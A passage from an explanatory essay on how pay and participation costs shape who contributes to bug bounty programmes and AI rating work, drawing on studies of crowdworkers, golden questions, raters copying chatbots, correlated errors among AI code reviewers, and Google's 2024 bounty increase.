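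When rewards depend on results, a pay cut drives out skilled people first only if their skill raises their earnings elsewhere by more than it raises their output in the programme. Under flat pay, accuracy doesn't change what a rater earns, so a rater on $20 an hour stays if nothing else pays better. If accurate raters generally have better alternatives, low flat pay will drive them out first.

Skill and outside options do not always go together. A laid-off professional may be an excellent rater with few alternatives. For bug hunters, the main alternative may be another bounty. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. According to a summary by Laszka and colleagues, rewards did not rise fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding more flaws, so hunters tended to move to newly launched programmes. The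 expert still gains $280 after paying the $20 fee, but might leave anyway if a similar programme offers $300 and charges nothing.

### How contributors differ from traders

Informed traders profit from the mistakes of noise traders, so when noise traders leave a market, some informed traders have to leave too. In a bug bounty, the developer pays the rewards, so an expert's income does not fall when mass submitters leave. It could even rise, because engineers with fewer bad reports to read can deal with the good ones sooner. A contest that funds its prizes from entry fees is an exception, because the weak entrants' fees go to the strong ones.

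Flat pay also protects unskilled people from the losses that noise traders suffer. A rater who guesses loses nothing, and may earn more per hour than a careful one if the pay is per task. Under a contingent reward, people who are wrong get nothing for their effort, but the mass submitter's effort costs only $1.

In a bug bounty, the engineers who triage reports take the market maker's role. A market maker sets prices that cover its losses to informed traders, but an engineer with a hundred reports has no such protection and must read them. If each report costs $50 to check, the programme pays an average of $1,083 for a valid report from the expert, $1,500 for one from the beginner and $6,000 for one from the mass submitter, including the reward. But the engineer usually finds out whether a report is right, while a market maker cannot tell from a single trade whether the trader was.

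Rating is more like a market, because a developer infers people's preferences from many unreliable choices, much as a market maker infers an asset's value from many trades.

Markets also need noise traders for liquidity, whereas nobody needs invalid bug reports. A developer loses nothing when someone who is always wrong leaves, but such contributors are rare. The mass submitter finds one real flaw per hundred reports on average, and today's beginners may become experts.

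Attackers further complicate the comparison with markets, because a trading tax falls on informed and noise traders alike, while attackers who compete with bug hunters to find flaws bear none of a programme's participation costs. In Oyama and colleagues' model of this competition, experts join a programme until the expected gain of the last to join just covers the participation cost. In a numerical example, raising that cost by 36% reduces the number of experts from about 26 to 9. With fewer rivals, each remaining expert searches harder, and their chance of being the first to find a given severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. But the experts' total search effort falls by 60%, and the number of flaws that attackers find first rises by 41%. A platform that looked only at the success of its active hunters would wrongly conclude that the pool had improved.

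Fewer reports also mean less triage, so the company can still benefit overall if checking is expensive enough. Oyama and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens in practice. Their model treats all experts as identical, so a higher cost changes how many take part but not the mix of skills. It also leaves out the low-quality reports that platforms introduced the rules to deter, so it understates the rules' benefits.

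The harm from losing experts also depends on whether hunters and attackers would have found the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite data from RAND, a research organisation, in which fewer than 1% of flaws were independently rediscovered within 90 days, but about 40% were within fourteen years. If overlap is that rare in the short run, losing some hunters helps attackers less than the model implies.

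Dávila and Parlatore's result from the trading models still applies. The skill mix of a pool depends on which group of participants reacts more strongly to a cost, just as their condition depended on which group of traders did.

### What the developer needs from the pool

A few skilled contributors may be worth more or less than a crowd of weaker ones, depending on what the developer wants from them.

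In a red-team contest to find a single prompt that defeats all of a model's safeguards, only the best attempt matters. A thousand people with no chance of finding such a prompt add nothing to one person with a 20% chance. A large pool can still help if the developer does not know in advance who the exceptional people are. If one red-teamer in a hundred is exceptional, a random group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, while a group of 50 has a 39% chance. An obstacle that halves the pool therefore does little harm if the exceptional people get past it, but a lot if they are as likely to give up as anyone else.

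When a developer combines ratings, the raters' average accuracy matters. If errors are independent, the majority answer of five raters who are each right 80% of the time will be correct 94% of the time. Matching that takes about 60 raters who are each right 60% of the time, so using them saves money only if each rating costs less than a twelfth as much. Raters who guess at random between two answers add no information, however many there are.

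A bug bounty usually aims for coverage, meaning the share of existing flaws that at least one person finds. If each of n people independently has a chance q of finding a given flaw, the chance that someone finds it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Here q is the chance that a person finds a particular flaw, which is not the same as their hit rate. A group of ten experts, each with q = 0.2, finds a given flaw 89% of the time. A group of a hundred novices, each with q = 0.03, finds it 95% of the time, so the novice group is better if only coverage matters.

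The novices also create far more triage. Suppose the software has ten flaws, and the experts and novices have the same hit rates as the expert and the beginner in the earlier example, 60% and 10%. On average, the experts make 33 reports, of which 20 are valid, including duplicates. The novices make 300, of which 30 are valid. Together, the novices find 9.5 of the ten flaws and the experts 8.9. If each report costs $50 to check, the novices' 267 extra reports cost about $13,300 and yield 0.6 of an extra flaw, or about $22,000 per flaw. That could be a good price for a flaw that would expose millions of users' data, but not for a minor one.

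The formula also treats q as fixed, although people may search less when they have more competition. In Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang's model (*Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, 2024), each hunter puts in less effort as the number of rivals grows, because the chance of being first falls. Doubling the pool would then add less coverage than the formula predicts.

### Thirty reviewers and seven flaws

Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known flaws. No reviewer found all seven, but Laszka and colleagues report that a random half of the reviewers would together have found all of them about 95% of the time.

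The coverage formula gives the same figure if each reviewer has about a 28% chance of finding each flaw, so a typical reviewer finds two of the seven. On the same assumptions, a group of five would find all seven only 22% of the time. A pool that becomes too small can therefore lose much of its benefit, even if the people who remain are as good as those who left.

Edmundson and colleagues also found that more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. If pay elsewhere depends on experience, a programme could lose the people who could earn the most elsewhere and still keep its best reviewers. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a rule that admits only people whose reports are mostly correct might exclude some of those who find the most real flaws.

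The application was small, and its flaws were of three well-known types. Fifteen ordinary developers might do much worse on a flaw that takes specialist knowledge to recognise. If such developers have no chance of finding it, the probability that all n of them miss it, (1 − q)^n, stays at 1 however large n becomes.

### When everyone uses the same tools

The coverage formula also assumes that people succeed and fail independently. This becomes doubtful when many of them use the same AI tools.

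Suppose all hundred novices run the same tool. It can detect only 30% of the flaws, and each run has a 10% chance of finding each of those. Each novice still finds 3% of the flaws on average. But together they find almost all of the detectable 30% and none of the rest, so coverage falls from 95% to about 30%. Another hundred people with the same tool would add practically nothing.

AI systems tend to miss the same flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI agents 265 code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a real flaw. The best agent found 78% of the flaws. Three of the leading agents together found 238, and adding the other five raised the total only to 242. All eight missed the remaining 23. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one flaw would be expected to escape all eight.

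Shared training data could explain this, but so could the difficulty of the flaws, since human reviewers may also miss the hardest ones. Yang and colleagues add that their grading may have been too strict in some cases. How a model searches also matters. One of the eight models, Claude Opus 5.5, found six of the missed flaws when it ran in software that Anthropic designed for security work, though at about ten times the usual cost per review.

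A mixture of tools finds more flaws than repeated use of one. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) at the security company AISLE tested ten inexpensive models on 95 real flaws that the company's AI system had discovered, and told the models which files to examine. Four runs of the best model found 65 flaws, while one run of each of the four best models found 68 on average. Twelve runs split among three cheaper models found 70, for about half the cost of the best model's four runs.

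On average across the ten models, a single run found 68% of the flaws the same model found in four runs. If that held for the best model, one run would find about 44 flaws. Four such runs would find about 87 if they were independent, but they actually found 65. Even all ten models together, with four runs each, found only 84.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports larger differences between models. It covers 24 combinations of model and settings, each run twice. Together the combinations found 265 confirmed security flaws, and the best combination found 160 of them. Each of 38 flaws was found by only one model, so a pool in which everyone chose the top-ranked model would have missed many flaws that a more varied pool found.

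Repeated scans add triage work even when they find no new flaws. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk had each model scan the same code five times. Of the known flaws that the models found, 85% turned up in all five scans. Of their other reports, only 14% turned up in all five, and half appeared just once. Some of these other reports may be correct, because the list of known flaws came from Snyk's own scanner. But if most are wrong, ten people using the same tool will each submit the same real flaws and a different set of false alarms.

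Developers of Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most servers, now receive many such duplicates. Willy Tarreau, who reads reports on the kernel's security list, wrote in the spring of 2026 that the list was getting 5 to 10 reports a day, compared with 2 or 3 a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of the new reports were correct, so the mass submitter's 1% hit rate would greatly understate the accuracy of reports to this list. But every day the list also got duplicates, in which two people reported the same bug, and Tarreau had never seen that happen before. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public knowledge, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

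Shared tools cause a different problem for ratings, because averaging removes errors that differ between raters but leaves errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. If raters all use the best chatbots, each rater may be right more often, but averaging their answers may help less.

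A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a group. If the errors of k raters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same items with an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on about 5% of the items, and no vote among them could have corrected those errors. Human raters who only sometimes consult AI would presumably have less in common.

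Duplicates also affect the decision to contribute, because many bounty programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. The p in the participation condition then becomes the chance of being both right and first. If people with AI tools report the flaw before the expert half the time, the expert's chance of a reward falls from 60% to 30%, and the expected gain falls from $300 to zero. The expert would do better to look for flaws that the tools miss, which would also add most to the pool's coverage.

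## Paid and volunteer raters: who keeps answering

Flat pay does not depend on accuracy, so a rater who is usually wrong has no financial reason to leave, and a careful rater may have more reason to. Suppose a platform pays 5 cents a question and never checks the answers. Someone who thinks about each question for a minute earns $3 an hour, while someone who answers at random every five seconds earns $36.

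Volunteers' only reward is the task itself, and how rewarding they find it may depend on how well they do it. People who know the answers to a quiz enjoy it, while those who don't get discouraged. Being right then works as a reward for good performance that costs the organiser nothing, and weak volunteers should leave without being dismissed.

### Volunteers and paid workers on the same quiz

*Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) tested this with a website of multiple-choice quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms and film directors. It recruited volunteers by advertising the quizzes through Google. The site used questions with known answers to estimate each visitor's accuracy. For questions with no known answer, it relied on what its more accurate visitors chose.

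The site also reported each visitor's contribution back to the advertising system, which gradually moved the ads to places that attracted more useful contributors. Ads for the medical quizzes ended up on health sites such as Mayo Clinic and HealthLine, whose readers tend to be well-informed laypeople rather than doctors. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked on an ad and 4,091 of them answered at least one question.

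Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich measured contributions in bits of information, because counting answers would have rewarded guessing. On a question with two options, a guess is worth nothing and an answer from someone who is always right is worth one bit. An answer from someone who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.53 bits, compared with 0.03 bits from someone who is right 60% of the time. It takes about 18 answers from the less accurate person to match one from the more accurate person, so a programme loses little information when its weakest contributors leave.

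Most volunteers gave a few answers and left. They were more likely to leave after getting questions wrong, and those who gave the most answers tended to be the most accurate.

The feedback the site gave people also affected who stayed. Showing the correct answer after each question raised the number of answers by about 15% and the total information by about 23%. Showing a running total of correct answers raised the number of answers by about 9% but slightly reduced the total information, apparently because it encouraged weak players to keep answering too. Like flat pay, a running total never falls, even for someone who is guessing.

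For comparison, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, at 5 cents a question. They also hired freelancers on another marketplace, oDesk, at their asking rates of $5 to $15 an hour. Both groups could earn a bonus based on their score. Their accuracy was still barely above chance, and the weak workers kept answering under both kinds of pay. The best paid worker was right 68% of the time and gave 40 answers.

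The bonus came on top of the basic pay, so someone with no hope of earning it still had a reason to continue. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich suggest paying nothing below a set score, which might remove weak workers. But they point out that this would not attract good ones if few people with the right knowledge use the marketplace.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of money, because the volunteers were recruited through advertisements that reached people interested in the subject, while the paid workers were not recruited for their knowledge of it. Paid workers spent about a minute on each question, compared with about ten seconds for volunteers, which suggests that many of the paid workers were trying but did not know the answers.

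Recruitment also made a large difference among the volunteers. An advertising campaign aimed at the subject of a quiz produced 2,866 answers, against 279 from an untargeted campaign with the same budget. Its answers were only about a fifth more informative on average, so most of the gain came from more people starting and each of them answering more. To separate the effect of pay from that of recruitment, an experimenter would have to pay a randomly chosen half of the volunteers. Quizz is good evidence that weak volunteers leave of their own accord, but weaker evidence that flat pay kept the weak workers answering.

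### What a bonus changes

A bonus that does not drive weak raters away might still make them try harder. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) ran a series of experiments on Mechanical Turk to find out when this happens. In the first, 1,000 workers each earned 50 cents for proofreading an article of 500 to 700 words, into which Ho and colleagues had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. After a worker accepted the job, a random draw decided whether they would hear about a bonus.

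| Offer on top of 50 cents | Extra mistakes found, compared with no bonus | Average total pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 | $1.50 |
| $1 for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found | 1.3 | $0.97 |

Both offers improved the work by the same amount, but the contingent one cost much less. Similar numbers of workers finished under each offer, and they had all chosen the job before hearing about the bonus. The improvement therefore came from more effort rather than better workers.

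Ho and colleagues suggest that an unconditional dollar made people more careful because workers never regarded the basic pay as unconditional. A client on Mechanical Turk can reject bad work, which leaves the worker unpaid and with a worse record, so a larger payment gives workers more to lose. In support of this, workers who learned that finding a single mistake would be enough to secure their pay found about 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who did not. Flat pay therefore carries some penalty for bad work, as long as people believe that somebody is checking.

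The size of the bonus mattered more than the requirements for earning it. Workers did about equally well whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found, but a threshold of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. On average, each extra dollar of bonus led workers to find another 1.4 mistakes, and most of the gain came from the first 50 cents or so. Ho and colleagues think this explains why earlier researchers disagreed about bonuses, since some had tested only very small ones and others only large ones.

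Bonuses also failed to improve work on some tasks. When 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with strong accents, those on flat pay got 75% of the words right, and none of three bonus schemes raised that figure. Workers who spent longer did no better. They had apparently reached the limit of their ability, so a client who wanted better transcripts would have needed different people. Ho and colleagues recommend first running a small trial on flat pay to see whether people who take longer do better work, in which case a bonus is worth trying.

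Rating a chatbot's answers probably falls somewhere between proofreading and transcription. Checking a long answer for factual errors takes time, and in a survey of data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. More time or a bonus might help them. But 87% of respondents regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for, and a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge a tax answer would still lack it with a bonus.

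Ho and colleagues designed their experiments so that pay would not affect who took part. Had they posted well-paid and badly paid versions of the same job together, most workers would have picked the better-paid one, and the two groups would not have been comparable. For a developer, this self-selection is part of recruitment. A platform known for paying for accuracy might attract more accurate raters over several months, an effect that experiments lasting a few minutes per worker cannot detect.

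### Golden questions

A platform has to measure raters' accuracy before it can pay them for it or dismiss them for lacking it. Platforms usually mix in *golden questions*, whose answers they already know, without telling raters which questions these are.

A short test wrongly passes or fails many raters. If a rater must get all five golden questions right, someone who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, while someone who is right 60% of the time passes with probability 8%. If a pool starts with equal numbers of both, only a third of it remains after the test, and 88% of those remaining are the more accurate raters. The test also removes four in ten of the more accurate raters.

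| Rater's accuracy | Passes if both of 2 are right | Passes if all 5 are right | Passes if at least 16 of 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 96% |
| 60% | 36% | 8% | 5% |
| 50% (guessing) | 25% | 3% | under 1% |

A longer test that allows a few errors keeps more good raters and removes more bad ones. It also costs more, because the platform pays for answers it already has.

Liu and colleagues tested golden questions on 90 raters from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each rater picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were golden questions, and raters who got both right received a bonus worth half their basic pay. The golden questions looked like the rest for 45 of the raters, while for the other 45 the same two questions included an instruction to choose a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

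Among raters given the disguised golden questions, those who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven questions, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With the obvious attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between those who passed and those who failed was therefore 11 percentage points with the disguised questions and 7 with the obvious checks. With so few raters and questions, however, chance alone could easily shift the difference between the two gaps by five points. The experiment supports the claim that people who fail golden questions also do worse on other questions, but not the claim that disguised questions work better than obvious checks. Because everyone could earn the bonus, we can't use the experiment to determine whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

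Raters who failed were still right 81% of the time. A platform that dismissed them would lose many correct ratings and may find it hard to hire equally accurate raters at the same price.

Raters can also adapt to the test. In Liu and colleagues' theoretical model, a rater who knows that the platform has many golden questions can predict the result well, and so reduces their effort until they only just pass. As a result, longer tests improve the system more slowly than ordinary statistics would imply. In the model, the randomness in who earns the bonus shrinks in proportion to

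1 / √(n × log n)

where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 to 100 questions reduces it by about 60%. If raters did not adapt, it would shrink exponentially and soon be negligible. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, partly because raters may learn to recognise a smaller set.

A golden question must also have a clear answer. If careful people split evenly between two answers, a rater's choice doesn't show how carefully they read them. Liu and colleagues therefore let a reward model pick the comparisons it was most confident about. On most of the six datasets they checked, human judgements matched such a model's on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. Producing golden questions this way takes little effort, but they will be the easiest in the set. A rater could pass every one and still have poor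 judgement on the difficult comparisons that the developer most wants human help with.

### Expert rates and pay cuts

When accuracy is hard to measure, developers often pay for credentials instead. On 4 December 2026, Handshake AI advertised a median rate of $180 an hour for medical and nursing work, while Invisible Technologies advertised $37, according to AITraining.jobs. For legal work, platform medians ranged from $20 to $141. A doctor who could earn $120 an hour elsewhere might consider Handshake AI's medical rate but probably not Invisible's, so two platforms that both sell "medical expertise" may be recruiting quite different people.

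High flat pay does not by itself select good raters, because it appeals just as much to unqualified people who think they can pass the screening. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" that was meant to employ experts in their fields to train Google's AI systems. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and reported by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information" and text from ChatGPT-like models.

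In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and offered the contractors similar work at $16, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Business Insider reported that some of them had been ranking models' answers. The cut gave contractors who could earn between $16 and $21 elsewhere a reason to leave, but Mercor has not published ratings from before and after it that would show whether those contractors were the more accurate raters.

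Many raters have other things to do. Mercor told Business Insider that it managed more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, or roughly $50 each. At $21 an hour, that is less than two and a half hours' work, although the average probably combines full days and idle ones. According to Bianet, skilled raters include people with full-time jobs who rate in their spare time. They can stop whenever the pay or the task no longer suits them.

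Katya, a former journalist who rated for Mercor, was saving for the first and last month's rent on a flat when the company cancelled her first project. The next offer came at half past six on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed, according to 凤凰网. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. A doctor with patients the next morning would probably have declined. Work that starts at such short notice suits people who have no other commitments or who need the money.

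Unpaid training has a similar effect. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week, summarising press reports, says that some workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform spent 40 hours on unpaid onboarding, and that effective pay fell from about $50 to about $20 an hour. At $20 an hour, a rater who completes that onboarding and then works 100 paid hours averages just over $14 an hour. Someone who could earn $150 an hour elsewhere would give up $6,000 during the onboarding alone. These reports are second-hand and may describe the worst cases, but even a much shorter onboarding would put off people who expect only a few hours of work.

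### Raters who ask a chatbot

A chatbot can reduce the effort of rating almost to nothing, and raters on flat pay keep the time they save. The effort falls most for raters who do not care about the answer, so they can stay more easily.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that less experienced researchers missed some. The most common warning signs were writing style and unusually fast work. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use AI for writing tasks.

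Comparable figures for ratings are hard to obtain because a click has no writing style to analyze. Raters can also wait a minute before clicking to avoid looking suspiciously fast. Golden questions are of limited help, because a good chatbot will almost always get right a question that a reward model answers with near certainty. A rater who copies a chatbot's choices could pass the test more reliably than a careful human.

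On some tasks, the copied answers might even be better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares AI models with 165 American crowdworkers at classifying texts from published political and social research. It reports that the models agreed with the original human coders about as often as those coders agreed with each other, while the crowdworkers agreed with the coders less often.

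Developers pay human raters to learn where people differ from the model, since a chatbot's own opinion is available for much less than a rater's wage. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, some of them with an AI model's suggested labels in view. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the experimenters used these labels to grade AI models, the models' scores rose sharply. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would similarly mistake the model's own views for human approval.

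Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to find raters who copy a chatbot when nobody knows the right answers. It builds on an older method called *peer prediction*, which scores raters by how well they agree with one another:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement on two different questions

Subtracting the second term removes agreement that has nothing to do with the questions, such as two people who always choose the first option.

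Suppose careful raters give the most common human answer 90% of the time, and the two options are equally common overall. Two careful raters will agree on 82% of shared questions and 50% of different ones, for a score of 0.32. Two raters who copy the same chatbot will agree on every shared question and 50% of different ones, for a score of 0.50. The older method would reward the copiers more.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer also ask a chatbot the questions, then compare only those to which it gave the same answer. Within such a set, two raters who copy the chatbot give matching answers whether they are answering the same question or different ones, so their score falls to zero. The careful raters' score depends on how much they agree beyond what the chatbot's answer predicts. It would stay at 0.32 if human and AI answers were unrelated, as they might be on matters of taste.

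| Two raters who both | Older score | Score among questions with the same AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Copy the same chatbot | 0.50 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two sets of subjective human labels, with simulated cheaters, and found it more robust than the alternatives across mixed crowds. It works best if the developer queries the same model that the cheaters use. It is designed to catch people who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly. Someone who forms an opinion and then adjusts it after seeing the chatbot's answer is much harder to detect.

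### Votes from the public

Developers and researchers also learn from people who compare answers for free. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Liu and colleagues checked their reward models against a published set of these comparisons, which covers about 33,000 questions. Some chatbots also show their users two answers side by side, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers how to train models on the users' choices.

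Like the Quizz volunteers, these voters are not paid to continue. They also wrote the questions, so they may know better than any hired rater what makes an answer useful. But the Quizz volunteers found out when they were wrong, which drove the weak ones away. A voter who picks an answer full of invented facts gets no such feedback and can go on enjoying the site. Volunteers leave when they dislike the task, so the inaccurate ones are more likely to leave only if being wrong is unpleasant.

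Zhao, Rush and Goyal calculated in 2024 that some models could move by up to five places in Chatbot Arena's ranking if one vote in ten came from people who did not care or who wanted to promote a particular model.

### When raters disagree and nobody is wrong

On questions with no correct answer, a rule or cost that removes unusual raters may remove viewpoints instead of errors. Losing these raters may therefore not be a gain, unlike losing the inaccurate raters discussed so far.

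Suppose 60 of 100 careful raters prefer short answers and 40 prefer detailed ones. The 40 are mostly professionals, and half of them leave when the platform introduces unpaid onboarding. Support for short answers rises from 60% to 75%. A reward model's estimate of the short answer's advantage, using the formula from the first section, would rise from 0.4 to 1.1 points. Agreement between two randomly chosen raters would also rise, from 52% to about 63%, so a manager who judged quality by agreement would think the pool had improved, even though no rater had become more accurate and none of those who left had been wrong.

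The PRISM dataset provides good evidence that preferences differ in this way. Kirk and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. They encouraged many of the participants to discuss values and controversial subjects, and linked every rating to the rater's profile. People with different backgrounds tended to raise different subjects, and the ranking of the models depended on who was in the sample.

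Developers have sometimes screened raters for agreement. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) chose about 40 contractors, partly by how well their judgements matched the researchers' own. These raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, hired without the screening test, agreed 77% of the time. The screening may have removed careless people, but it did not make the group's opinions more uniform.

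The tools for catching bad raters can have the same bias. A peer-prediction score is lower for someone whose honest views are rare. If a reward model chooses the golden questions, raters who disagree with it on matters of taste could fail, and the next model would learn from those who agreed. If many raters used chatbots, the pool would become more uniform still. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 127 researchers described the effects of AI-written answers. Of these, 24 said the answers made the data less varied, and 16 said the answers reflected a narrower range of human perspectives.

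Raters can also disagree because some of them make mistakes. The crowdworkers in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disagreed more about ambiguous texts than about clear ones, as one would expect of careful readers. But they matched the original coders less often than the AI models did, even on the clear texts. Those texts left little room for legitimate disagreement, so at least some of the gap was probably error.

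Careless answers can also hide the differences between groups that critics of screening want to protect. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another prefer answer A. If half the people in each group click at random, the figures become 65% and 45%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. Removing the random clickers restores the original gap. A developer that wants to hear from minorities therefore has a reason to screen out careless raters, as long as the screening does not test for opinions.

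One way to do this is to test raters only with golden questions that careful people from every group answer the same way, such as whether a response followed an instruction to reply in French. Low pay and unpaid onboarding can't make this distinction, because they remove people based on what their time is worth, not how they answer. A developer can make up for these losses by recruiting more people from the groups that have shrunk, but only if it records who its raters are, as Kirk and colleagues did.

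## What happens when a bug bounty pays more

Unlike a rater on flat pay, a bug hunter gains from higher rewards only by finding something. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for a software flaw from $31,337 to $101,010. If a beginner has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding such a flaw in a month and an expert has a 2% chance, the increase adds about $7 to the beginner's expected earnings that month and about $1,400 to the expert's. It should therefore attract experts, or make them search harder, and have little effect on beginners.

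Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google Research, used the company's own records to see what happened.

### The July 2024 increase

Google had barely changed these rewards since 2013, and the increases varied by application. The maximum reward for a flaw that lets an attacker run their own code on Google's servers more than tripled in the most sensitive applications and rose from $31,337 to $75,000 in ordinary ones. Rewards for the same flaw in the lowest-priority applications stayed between $1,337 and $5,000.

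The records cover January 2023 to December 2024, with 18 months before the increase and six months from July onwards. Wang and colleagues merged duplicates and counted only the bugs that Google's reviewers classified as vulnerabilities, leaving 957 bugs from 487 people. They excluded bugs from special events and grants, which Google often aims at its best hunters. They stopped at the end of 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and AI tools for writing reports became popular.

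The comparison group was two Google programmes whose reward tables did not change, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. In these programmes, 199 people reported 367 bugs. Very few hunters moved between these programmes and the one with higher rewards.

### More flaws, especially valuable ones

The average number of bugs rose 37%, from 35.4 a month to 48.3. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is 4 to 22 bugs a month. But a before-and-after comparison also counts any growth that was already under way, so Wang and colleagues fitted one line to the monthly totals before July 2024 and another to those afterwards. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, uses the gap between the two lines in July to estimate the immediate effect of the pay increase. The gap was 10 bugs a month, with an interval from −8 to 28, so there may have been no immediate rise.

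Finding a flaw can take months, so the increase might have changed the trend instead of causing a jump. Wang and colleagues found no clear change in the slope either. In a further test, two separate lines fit the totals better than one. Something probably changed around July, but this test does not identify the cause.

The evidence is stronger for valuable flaws, which Wang and colleagues defined in three ways. The *tier* of a flaw reflects the importance of the system it affects, its *severity* describes the attack itself, and reviewers assign *merit* to reports of exceptional quality. For each group, they calculated an *elasticity*, the percentage change in contributions divided by the percentage change in reward. They used the average reward Google paid, not the advertised maximum.

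| | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Rise in average reward paid | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | 76% | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

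Wang and colleagues published numbers that imply about six top-tier flaws in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it. Chance alone would almost never produce such a change. Their regression discontinuity also shows a jump of 2.3 top-tier flaws a month, which they consider their closest evidence of a causal effect.

The size of the elasticity is much less certain, because it depends on those six early flaws. If hunters had found eight at the same average rewards, the estimate would have been about 5.2 instead of 7.2. The safer conclusion is only that top-tier flaws rose by more than the reward did.

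Higher pay had a much weaker effect on severity. Hunters found more flaws in Google's most important systems and wrote more exceptional reports, but the total number of severe flaws they found rose only slightly faster than the number of bugs overall.

Hunters also seem to have neglected ordinary applications. The published shares imply that the number of flaws found in this tier fell from about ten a month to seven, even though its maximum rewards had risen. Top-tier rewards were now higher still, and time spent on ordinary applications left less for sensitive ones.

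Google's monthly bill for these bugs rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. If the higher rewards caused all the growth in bugs reported, each extra bug cost roughly $11,500. That would be expensive for a typical bug, but cheap if finding one of the extra top-tier bugs prevented a serious breach.

### Professionals and incidental hunters

Wang and colleagues next compared veterans, who had reported something to the programme before the increase, with newcomers. Veterans found about the same share of all bugs as in earlier six-month periods, but many more of the top-tier and high-merit ones. Newcomers also found more of the valuable bugs than earlier newcomers had.

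The number of newcomers did not rise, even counting only those who found a valid bug. But several newcomers found unusually many bugs in their first six months, and none of them had moved from another Google programme.

Wang and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing *professional* from *incidental* researchers. Professionals earn a large part of their income from finding flaws, so they compare rewards when choosing targets. Incidental researchers hunt as a hobby or come across a flaw while using a Google product. They need enough money to make writing a report worth the trouble, but a higher reward does little to help them come across another flaw. Since most participants are incidental, the number of newcomers stays flat when rewards rise, and a few professionals produce most of the change.

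This explanation fits the data well, but Wang and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results. They had no information about anyone's job or income, so they could not check whether the productive newcomers were professionals.

The model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* makes a similar distinction and leads to the same prediction. Expert hunters can look for severe flaws, while non-experts look only for minor ones. When experts concentrate on severe flaws, each one's effort is

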